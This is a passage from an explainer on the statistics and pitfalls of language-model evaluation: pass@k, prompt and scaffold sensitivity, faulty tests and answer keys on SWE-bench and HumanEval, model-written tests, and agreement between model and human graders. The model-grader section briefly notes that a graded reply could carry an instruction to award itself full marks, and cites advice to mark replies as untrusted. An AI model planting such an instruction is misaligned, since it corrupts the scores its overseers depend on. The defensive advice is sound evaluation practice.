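where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The suite's score is the average over its cases.

If a test case passes in 8 of 10 attempts, every one of the 120 possible sets of three attempts includes at least one pass, because only two attempts failed. But only 56 of those sets consist entirely of passes.

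| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 8/10 | 80% | Will a customer who asks once get a passing answer? |
| pass@3 | 1 − 0/120 | 100% | Will at least one of three attempts pass? |
| pass^3 | 56/120 | 47% | Will three customers who send the same message all get a passing answer? |

Pass@3 suits a programmer who can test three solutions and keep one that works, but it is little use to a customer who can't tell which of three answers is right. The 100% score is also an estimate, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would still fail three times in a row in 0.8% of cases.

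A simpler method puts the observed 80% into 1 − (1 − *p*)³ for pass@3 and *p*³ for pass^3, which gives 99.2% and 51.2%. On average, this method makes pass@*k* too low and pass^*k* too high, because the errors in an estimated *p* no longer cancel out after cubing.

A suite's overall pass rate is not enough to calculate pass^*k*, the chance that a model passes a task on all *k* attempts. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance of passing every task, it would have passed only 2% on all eight, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

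### Changes to the prompt

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation. If a prompt template lowers every score by 4 points, running 10,000 cases will give a precise estimate of the lowered score.

Early studies found that small changes to a prompt could change scores greatly. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting, such as capital letters, spaces and the separators after words like "Answer". Across 53 tasks, with ten formats for each, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. The largest gap was 76 points, for the model LLaMA-2-13B. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time.

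Much of this sensitivity may have come from how testers scored the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried 12 prompt templates on seven models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the harness first scored the open models by comparing the probabilities of the options. Across the templates, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25%, about what guessing would achieve, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemma-2 wrote out its answers and another model graded them, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier. A model grader isn't essential, since on mathematics problems a rule that recognised equivalent expressions gave equally steady scores.

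A model's average score can stay stable while its individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and only 52% of the GPQA-Diamond questions got the same verdict every time. The researchers regard the effect of templates as minimal, which is fair for the average but less so for an engineer investigating why one particular case broke after a prompt change. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several other studies in which paraphrases changed individual answers while overall accuracy held steady.

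Newer models are still sensitive to some changes. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. These are the average falls, in percentage points, from the original version to the worst variant of each kind:

| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, and split, merged or missing words | 6.5 | 9.3 |
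| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

The figures are probably too high, because Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once and then picked the worst, which may have scored low partly through bad luck. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The pattern is still useful. For these two models, which were among the best in late 2025, decorative formatting lowered scores by a point or two on average, while damaged words lowered them by several points. The shop's customers make typos, so its test cases should include typos at the rate customers make them.

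### Scaffolds, limits and machines

The set-up can affect an agent's score in more ways. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard that used the same model with different scaffolds. The median gap between a model's best and worst entries was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved 168 of the 500 problems in one scaffold and 317 in another. The teams behind these entries also differed in skill and effort, so the scaffold wasn't the only cause. Repeat entries with the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points.

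A controlled experiment with newer models found smaller effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with downloadable weights on the same 642 coding tasks in three scaffolds. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
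|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold made little difference to the two stronger models' scores, but those scores were so close to 100% that they had little room to change. Inkling's score differed by 7.5 points between scaffolds. Token use varied more than scores did, and Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent as in Pi.

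The effect of scaffold choice on model rankings depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. The 0.15 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58.

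Time limits can also turn unfinished work into failures. Dan and colleagues gave each agent 50 minutes per task and then graded whatever code it had written. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks but still passed 65 of them, so a longer limit could have raised its score by 2 points at most. A token budget can lower the score in a similar way, by an amount that depends on which runs it cuts short. In the comparison of scaffolds, which had no cap on reasoning tokens or turns, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the median successful one, so a moderate cap would probably have stopped more failing runs than successful ones.

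The computing resources available during a run, such as memory, also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. The experiment changed only the computing resources, not the model, harness or tasks. At the strictest setting, the system shut down any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even for a moment, and infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks. With no limit, these errors fell to 0.5% and the pass rate was 6 percentage points higher.

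Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the pass rate didn't change by more than chance would explain. Beyond that point, the pass rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of standard software packages, which uses up the memory on a small machine before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and succeed on small or large machines. A tight limit therefore favours agents that use fewer resources, which is reasonable if the agent will run on small machines.

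On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, running with five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and match.

### Low scores and poor elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's ability with suitable prompts, tools, time and attempts. If an agent really completes a task, the model can do it with that set-up. A failure is weaker evidence about the model's ability, because the cause may be a missing tool, a short time limit or a prompt that suits a different model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The first score alone would understate what the model can do by at least 9.5 points, and a better scaffold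 might raise the score again.

The shop only needs the score in the scaffold it will use, even if the model could do better in another. Testers assessing the risk of cyberattacks should keep improving the prompts, tools and budgets until the score stops rising, and even then the result is only the highest score they could get.

The same effects make it risky to compare scores from different harnesses. One developer may have used its own scaffold, a generous time limit and large machines, while another used a standard scaffold with strict limits. They may also have run different cases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure issues. Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477, or 70%. Its score on the full 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%,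 depending on how many of the missing 23 it would have solved. A rival with a published score of 69% on all 500 could be ahead or behind, and finding out would require running both models on the same cases in the same harness.

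## How often do fixed tests and answer keys give the wrong verdict?

Repeating a run or adding cases reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct grading errors. Code tests and answer keys sometimes give wrong verdicts too, and on some widely used benchmarks auditors have found faults in more than a quarter of the tasks they checked.

### From the true rate to the reported one

The formula for the shop's pass rate is easier to work with in terms of how often each kind of answer passes. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct, *s* the chance that a correct one passes (0.95 in the shop's first suite) and *f* the chance that a wrong one passes (0.45). The reported pass rate is then

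*r* = *s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)

Suppose that *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 0.54 + 0.12, or 66%. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.63 + 0.09, or 72%. Both scores are too high, and the real gap of 10 points shrinks to 6, because every gap is multiplied by *s* − *f*. The two kinds of error cancel out for a model that is right 75% of the time. Above that, scores are too low, and a perfect model would score only 90%.

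Anyone who knows *s* and *f* can work backwards:

*p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

A reported 72% then gives 0.42/0.6, or 70%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction is risky when *s* and *f* are close, because dividing by their small difference magnifies every error. On 200 cases, a pass rate of 72% has a standard error of 3.2 points, while the corrected rate of 70% has a standard error of 5.3 points. Errors in *s* and *f* also shift the corrected rate. If *f* were really 0.2, the true rate would be 74%, and if it were 0.4, the true rate would be 64%. Estimating *s* and *f* requires marking a sample of answers by hand, and small samples give imprecise estimates. If 45 of 50 correct answers pass, the Wilson interval for *s* runs from 79% to 96%.

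Applying one model's *f* to another is also unsafe. Suppose a second model is right only 65% of the time, but its wrong answers are so plausible that half of them pass. It scores 76% and overtakes the model that is right 70% of the time. Sometimes the formula reveals the problem by giving an impossible result. With *s* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.3, a reported 92% would mean the model was right 103% of the time.

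Audits rarely measure *s* or *f* directly. In the example with a true rate of 70%, an auditor who checked only the passes would find that 12.5% of them were wrong (0.09/0.72). One who checked only the failures would find that 25% of them were correct (0.07/0.28). These figures differ from the test's underlying error rates, since 30% of wrong answers pass (*f*) and 10% of correct answers fail. To interpret an audit, a reader therefore has to know which answers or tasks the auditors checked.

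### Code tests that miss bugs

HumanEval, a benchmark from 2021, consists of 164 short Python problems. The model gets a function's name and a description of what it should do, and the grader runs the model's code on test inputs, with an average of 9.6 tests per problem. One problem is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's solution passed all the tests for that problem, even though it sorted the elements and then converted them to a Python set, which doesn't keep its contents in order.

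In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) presented EvalPlus, a method for finding such bugs. They showed ChatGPT the reference solution to each problem and asked for difficult inputs, getting about 30 per problem. A program then made about 1,000 more by changing these slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. They ran the model's code and the reference solution on each input and compared the outputs. This raised the average number of tests to 764 per problem.

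Almost every score fell. GPT-4's went from 88.4% to 76.2%, or from 145 problems to 125. If the longer suite is right, 39 of GPT-4's solutions were wrong, and the original tests had passed 20 of them. The same arithmetic gives an estimate of *f* for other models:

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed all tests | Wrong solutions that the original tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 20 of 39 (51%) |
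| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| CodeLlama-34B | 85 | 70 | 15 of 94 (16%) |
| StarCoder | 56 | 48 | 8 of 116 (7%) |
| CodeGen-2B | 40 | 34 | 6 of 130 (5%) |

Stronger models tended to have a higher *f*, probably because their remaining mistakes involve unusual inputs that a short suite leaves out, rather than the ordinary inputs on which a weak model's code often fails. A suite that was adequate for one generation of models can therefore be too lenient for the next.

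The added tests also changed some rankings. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests but moved ahead of it on the longer suite. Their leads were two and six problems out of 164, too few to show which model is better.

The choice of tests matters more than the number. Liu and colleagues also built a small suite of about 16 tests per problem, selected because they caught the most bugs. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its score on the full suite of 764 tests per problem.

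EvalPlus relies on the reference solutions being correct, but Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 (11%) of those in HumanEval. One of these, a function for checking dates, rejected the 31st of every month because its programmer had left out a pair of brackets. None of the original tests caught the error.

A test can also run on many inputs but check too little of each output. If a function should return the largest number in a list, a test whose only condition is that the result is in the list will also accept the smallest. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) asked 24 models to write complete conditions for 40 programs. When the researchers added automatically generated tests to their hand-written ones, they found wrong conditions that the hand-written tests alone would have accepted.

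### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or feature request) with the change the project's developers made to resolve it. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before that change, then submits a patch, a set of edits to the code.

The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests passed before the patch and should still pass, so they catch patches that break something else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

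The developers' solution, known as the gold patch, passes all the tests. This is weak evidence that the tests are fair, because the developers wrote the new tests to check their own change. A test may rely on a name or design choice that appears in the gold patch but not in the issue.

OpenAI knew about this problem when it released SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Experienced software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three working independently on each, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed well specified and fairly tested.

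### Tests that reject correct code

By early 2026, progress on those 500 tasks had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

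The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow: they required particular implementation details and rejected other working solutions. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The task is to make one of pylint's programs read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' solution added a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name. A correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error before the tests can check it.

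The tests for a task from sympy, a mathematics library, check for more than the task description asks. The developers fixed three separate issues with one function in a single change, and the tests cover all three. The description covers only one, a missing solution to a type of equation. Models often fixed that issue and failed because of the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 often failed them, and a model is likely to fail often on a task that rejects correct solutions. The engineers found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 are flawed too. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached. A model could still score higher by guessing a required name or remembering it from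 the project's published code.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and withdrew its recommendation.

In the second audit, an automated filter looked at the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then examined those tasks by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each, which put the number of broken tasks at 200, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks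 the filter didn't flag, so the counts exclude any broken tasks among them.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds, three of which lower scores:

| Flaw | Wrong verdict | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | A working solution fails because it lacks an implementation detail that the prompt doesn't mention | Lower |
| Underspecified prompt | A reasonable solution fails because the tests check a requirement that the prompt leaves out | Lower |
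| Misleading prompt | A solution that follows the prompt fails because the tests require something else | Lower |
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete solution passes | Higher |

The investigator agents put 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks in the low-coverage group, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Excluding that group leaves about 170 tasks, by the agents' count, with flaws that work against a correct solution. But a model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 of the 170, even though they are classed as broken. A model may pass such a task by guessing what the tests require from the conventions in the surrounding code, or because it saw the original solution in training. These flaws can favour models that guess well or have memorised more public code, so they don't lower every score equally.

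The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that this time OpenAI didn't name a replacement. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June.

### Tests that accept incorrect code

Both of OpenAI's audits were better suited to finding false failures than false passes. The first started from tasks that a model often failed. The second used a filter that examined failed attempts, among other things, and a task that every model passes raises little suspicion.

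The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described a review of 100 randomly chosen tasks, carried out with help from Claude. In many of them, the tests barely checked the requested feature. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply one, so an agent could pass without implementing the main request.

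The same review found a task that requires a wrong answer, in flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The task involves an "is not one of" operator. The number 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the result should be true, but the test requires false. The project's developers had made this mistake and later fixed it, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the fix. In a comment on the post, another user reported auditing the whole benchmark and finding 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable, which is close to the 23% that OpenAI's agents judged unfair to correct solutions.

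In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for false passes on SWE-bench Verified and the 300-task SWE-bench Lite. They asked GPT-4o to write extra tests for each task, then ran these on the gold patch and on agent patches that had already passed the original tests. When an agent's patch and the gold patch behaved differently, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were at fault.

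One task, from the charting library seaborn, requires a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data in either of two inputs, *x* and *y*. The original test has gaps in both inputs. One agent's patch removed the gaps from each input separately and raised an error if their lengths then differed. It passed the original test but fails when only *x* has a gap.

Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for the 26 Verified tasks, and 92 of these (15.7%) were wrong. For the Lite tasks, 170 of 599 passing patches (28.4%) were wrong. These percentages apply only to tasks already known to have weak tests. An agent that passed all 26 Verified tasks would have about four false passes on average, which would add 0.8 percentage points to its score on the full 500 tasks. The search for weak tests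 used GPT-4o and may have missed some, so the real effect could be larger.

The harness also caused wrong verdicts. SWE-bench determines which tests passed by searching the log of each run for patterns of text, but the program that did this couldn't handle entries that ran over more than one line. In a task from the web framework Django, it recorded "Regression for #9362", a comment about a test, as the test's name. The real test was then missing from the list of those that a patch had to pass. Yu and colleagues wrote a better program, which changed the recorded lists for more than half of the tasks in both versions and exposed 79 false passes in Verified and 64 in Lite.

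With both corrections, the researchers identified 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had marked as passes. The corrections changed the rank of 24.4% of entries on the Verified leaderboard and 40.9% on Lite. Many entries had nearly equal scores, so losing a few passes was enough to reorder them. The first and second entries on Verified became tied.

The two kinds of flaw need opposite corrections, and a benchmark can have both. Removing only the tasks with overly strict tests will raise scores, and adding only stricter tests will lower them. If 10% of a benchmark's verdicts are false failures and 10% are false passes, its overall pass rate could be exactly right even though a fifth of the verdicts are wrong.

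### Wrong answer keys

Questions with one short answer don't need code tests, but someone still has to write the answer key. In 2024, researchers rechecked thousands of MMLU questions by hand and released the result as MMLU-Redux, which labels the faulty questions by type of error. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks in subjects such as arithmetic, logic and reading comprehension.

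They gave every question to several leading models, then checked by hand each question on which at least one model's answer differed from the key. This saves a lot of reading, since most questions on these benchmarks are easy for current models. The method gives only a minimum count of errors, because it misses any faulty question on which all the models agree with the key.

Some of the answers were wrong. One arithmetic problem begins, "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies," and asks how many bags there are, but the answer key gives 2. Other questions had no right answer. A problem in GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, starts with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. A multiple-choice question about a curve leaves out the equations that define it. SQuAD2.0, a reading test, includes questions that can't be answered from the passage, to test whether models abstain.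 Some of these make no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

About 5% of the GSM8K questions were faulty. In the reading tests, up to 30% were, mostly because the questions were so open-ended that no answer key could list every acceptable answer. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty questions and reference answers accounted for more than half of the models' apparent mistakes.

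A wrong answer key usually produces false failures, but it also passes a model that makes the same mistake as whoever wrote it. These errors matter most near the top of the scale. The best models scored about 95% on GSM8K, and many researchers assumed that errors in the benchmark accounted for the missing 5%. A model that answered every sound question correctly would score about 95%, but so would one that made a few real mistakes and matched the key on a few faulty questions.

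Vendrow and colleagues made "platinum benchmarks" by correcting wrong answers and removing bad questions from existing benchmarks, so that a perfect score should be possible. On most of them, no model available in early 2025 got every question right. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and models had to identify what "it" refers to. Most wrongly chose the pen instead of the coffee. Errors in the original benchmarks had made weaknesses like this one hard to see.

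Answer keys are harder to check when the questions are at expert level. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse disputed many of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from specialists. Settling a dispute about a chemical reaction may take a specialist and a search of the literature. Disagreement between models is also a less efficient way to find faulty questions, because strong models often get expert-level questions wrong even when the key is right, and reviewers have to read far more sound questions for each faulty one they find.

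### When models write the tests

Writing tests by hand is slow, so many teams ask a language model to write them. Three studies from 2026 suggest that teams should check these tests before trusting them.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied coding agents that work through a series of requests on the same project. The agents usually declared a request finished once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. In a separate experiment, four models wrote test suites from a written specification without seeing any solution. Cuadron and Gupta then ran the suites on the project developers' code, which they knew to be correct, and on faulty code for the same request:

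| Model that wrote the tests | Suites that passed the correct code | Suites that failed faulty code | Projects behind the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |

The first column gives estimates of *s*, the highest of which is only slightly above 0.5. The second gives estimates of 1 − *f*. For Claude Fable 5, *f* is 0.87 and *s* is 0.56. If both values held for the same set of tasks, a better programmer would get a lower score. The evidence for *f* is thin, though. Cuadron and Gupta could measure it only on projects where the model had produced faulty code, and for Claude Fable 5 the 95% interval for the share of faulty code that failed is 1% to 29%.

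In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,560 correct and 904 faulty solutions to the HumanEval problems, using the EvalPlus tests to tell them apart. Models then wrote a test suite for each problem from its description alone. Suites by four open-weight Qwen2.5 models passed only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions but rejected at least 94% of the faulty ones. When GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote suites without step-by-step reasoning, those suites passed 36% and 44% of the correct solutions, respectively.

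Tests written by the largest Qwen2.5 model passed 42% of correct programs (*s* = 0.42) and 3% of faulty ones (*f* = 0.03). A programmer who was right 70% of the time would score about 31% on these tests, and one who was right 60% of the time would score about 27%. The scores rank the two programmers correctly but are less than half their true success rates. Someone who looked only at how much faulty code the tests caught would think them excellent, but a suite can catch nearly every bug by rejecting nearly all code.

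Most of the errors came from Qwen2.5 suites that failed the reference solution, which usually rejected the other correct solutions too. Suites that passed the reference solution rejected about 5% or less of the other correct ones. So *s* here mostly reflects the share of problems with a usable suite, and the problems without one add failures for every model without helping to compare them. Running a suite on a known correct answer is therefore a useful way to find the unusable suites.

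Most of the unusable suites ran but expected the wrong output. Of 164 suites that one Qwen2.5 model wrote, 115 rejected the reference solution for this reason and only 15 crashed. When Chen and colleagues replaced the wrong expected values with the reference solution's output, the repaired suites still rejected about 95% of the faulty code. The model had chosen good inputs but miscalculated the answers. A similar mistake in the shop's suite would be to test the 30-day limit sensibly, with a parcel that arrived on 3 March, but require the reply to give the deadline as 3 April instead of 2 April. Some suites also enforced rules that weren't in the problem description, such as requiring an error message for inputs it never mentioned.

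Letting a model reason before it writes tests can make the tests reject fewer correct solutions. On a sample of 80 problems, reasoning raised the share of correct solutions that passed Claude Opus 4.8's test suites from 49% to 79%. For GPT-5.1, the share fell from 39% to 32%, a change that could be due to chance.

Model-written tests can also pass faulty programs. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, had five models write programs and then generated tests for them. They discarded the bugs that almost any test would reveal and kept the hardest one for each task, which left 6,066. For about a third of these bugs, the generated tests included an input that made the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, but a test failed as a result for only 1% to 2% of the bugs.

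The tests again missed bugs because their expected outputs were wrong. Hamidi and colleagues cite earlier findings that models base expected outputs more on the code than on the specification. If the code wrongly gives customers 14 days for a refund, the model writes a test that expects 14 days, and the faulty code passes. When the researchers hid the code and supplied only the task description, detection improved by around 6.6% on average. The bugs were unusually hard, so tests would miss a smaller share of ordinary mistakes.

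The two results probably differ largely because the models were given different information. Chen and colleagues' models had only a description and had to work out the expected outputs themselves, so they often rejected correct code. Hamidi and colleagues' models often accepted faulty code because they could copy its behaviour. A high pass rate on tests that a model wrote after reading the program may therefore show only that the tests match the program's existing behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

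## Can another language model be trusted to grade the answers?

String rules, answer keys and code tests work when a correct answer has a predictable form. The shop can search a reply for "30 days", but a string rule can't check whether a reply explains a refusal clearly. Human graders can judge this, but they are slow. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts took more than an hour on average to grade each comparison. Many teams therefore use a second language model to grade these answers.

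### How a model grader works

As in the shop's politeness check, the harness sends the grader a reply and a written rubric. It can also add the customer's message and a reference answer or the returns policy, so that the grader can check the facts. If the reply is "You can get a refund within 14 days", the grader might return "fail", a score of 0 and the reason "The policy allows 30 days." Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge* advises teams to label the reply as untrusted in the grading prompt, because a reply could contain an instruction to give it full marks.

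In single-answer grading, the grader scores one reply or marks it pass or fail. In pairwise comparison, it compares two replies to the same message and picks the better one or declares a tie, so the result is a win rate instead of a pass rate. With an itemised rubric, it answers a separate yes-or-no question for each criterion, such as whether the reply gives the 30-day limit and whether it explains when the period starts. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 conversations.

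Comparing ten models in pairs takes 45 judgments per question, and the number grows quickly as models are added. Scoring each answer separately takes only ten, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that these scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift if the grader changes.

### How often graders agree with people

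Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on pairs of answers to the 80 questions in MT-Bench. When neither judge called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

Later studies made the same comparison on expert material. GDPval tested a specially trained grader on professional work. *InsightPro* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to score research ideas, and *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare AI-written research reports. *MKA* (2026) tested a grader on narrow factual criteria, such as whether a computed value was within a set tolerance.

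| Study | Measure | Grader and experts | Between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Same preference | 66% | 71% |
| *InsightPro* | Correlation of scores | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Same preference | 68% | 58% |
| *MKA* | Same verdict on a criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |

The 68% comes from only ten pairs of reports, and its 95% interval is 54% to 80%. In InsightPro, agreement was lower with weaker graders, falling to 0.43 for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The figures for MKA are high because its criteria leave little to opinion, which makes grading much easier.

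### Agreement by chance

Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers pass. Suppose people find 180 of the shop's 200 replies polite and 20 rude. Two graders could both agree with them 90% of the time:

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Polite replies it passes | 180 of 180 | 164 of 180 |
| Rude replies it fails | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement with people | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90% | 77.2% |
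| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |

Grader A passes everything, so it's useless for finding rude replies. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that would result if the grader handed out the same number of passes and fails at random:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Grader B passes 84% of replies and people pass 90%, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10, or 0.772. By the same formula, GPT-4's 85% agreement in 2023 gives a kappa of 0.70, since chance would produce 50% agreement, and its 66% agreement with ties included gives 0.49, since chance would produce 33%.

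Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated kappa for 21 graders. The best reached only 0.51 on MT-Bench, probably because people often disagree about which answer they prefer. Progress is much clearer on *JudgeBench* (2024), where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Kappa there was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Norman and colleagues turned off reasoning for some models, including GPT-5.4, so it may do better in normal use.

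A model grader with a good kappa can still get the pass rate badly wrong. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model grader and human raters gave the same verdict on 88.3% of answers to legal questions, which gives a kappa of 0.74. But 10.8% of all answers were false failures and only 0.9% were false passes, so the grader reported a pass rate of 62.1%, compared with 72.0% from the human raters.

### Which people the grader agrees with

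How well a language model's grades agree with human grades also depends on which humans did the grading. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one language model's scores for 1,600 summaries with scores from three experts and five crowd workers. The model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61, but with the crowd workers' at only 0.03 to 0.07. The experts' scores predicted the crowd workers' no better than the model's did.

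Model graders often do better than crowd workers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared both with trained human coders on texts from 14 papers, and the models were closer to the coders in 11 of them. Model graders can also be more consistent than people. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three model graders agreed more closely among themselves than three human annotators did (0.82 against 0.69 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa).

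Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy, because the models may make the same mistakes. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports an astronomy study in which models and people labeled 90 items. Two leading models from different companies agreed with a kappa of 0.60, but two human annotators reached only 0.17, and no model agreed well with either annotator.

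Expert panels can be noisy too. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers from four systems, then had three of those systems judge the same comparisons. The systems' rankings generally matched the physicians' at the top but not in the order of the rest. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5.

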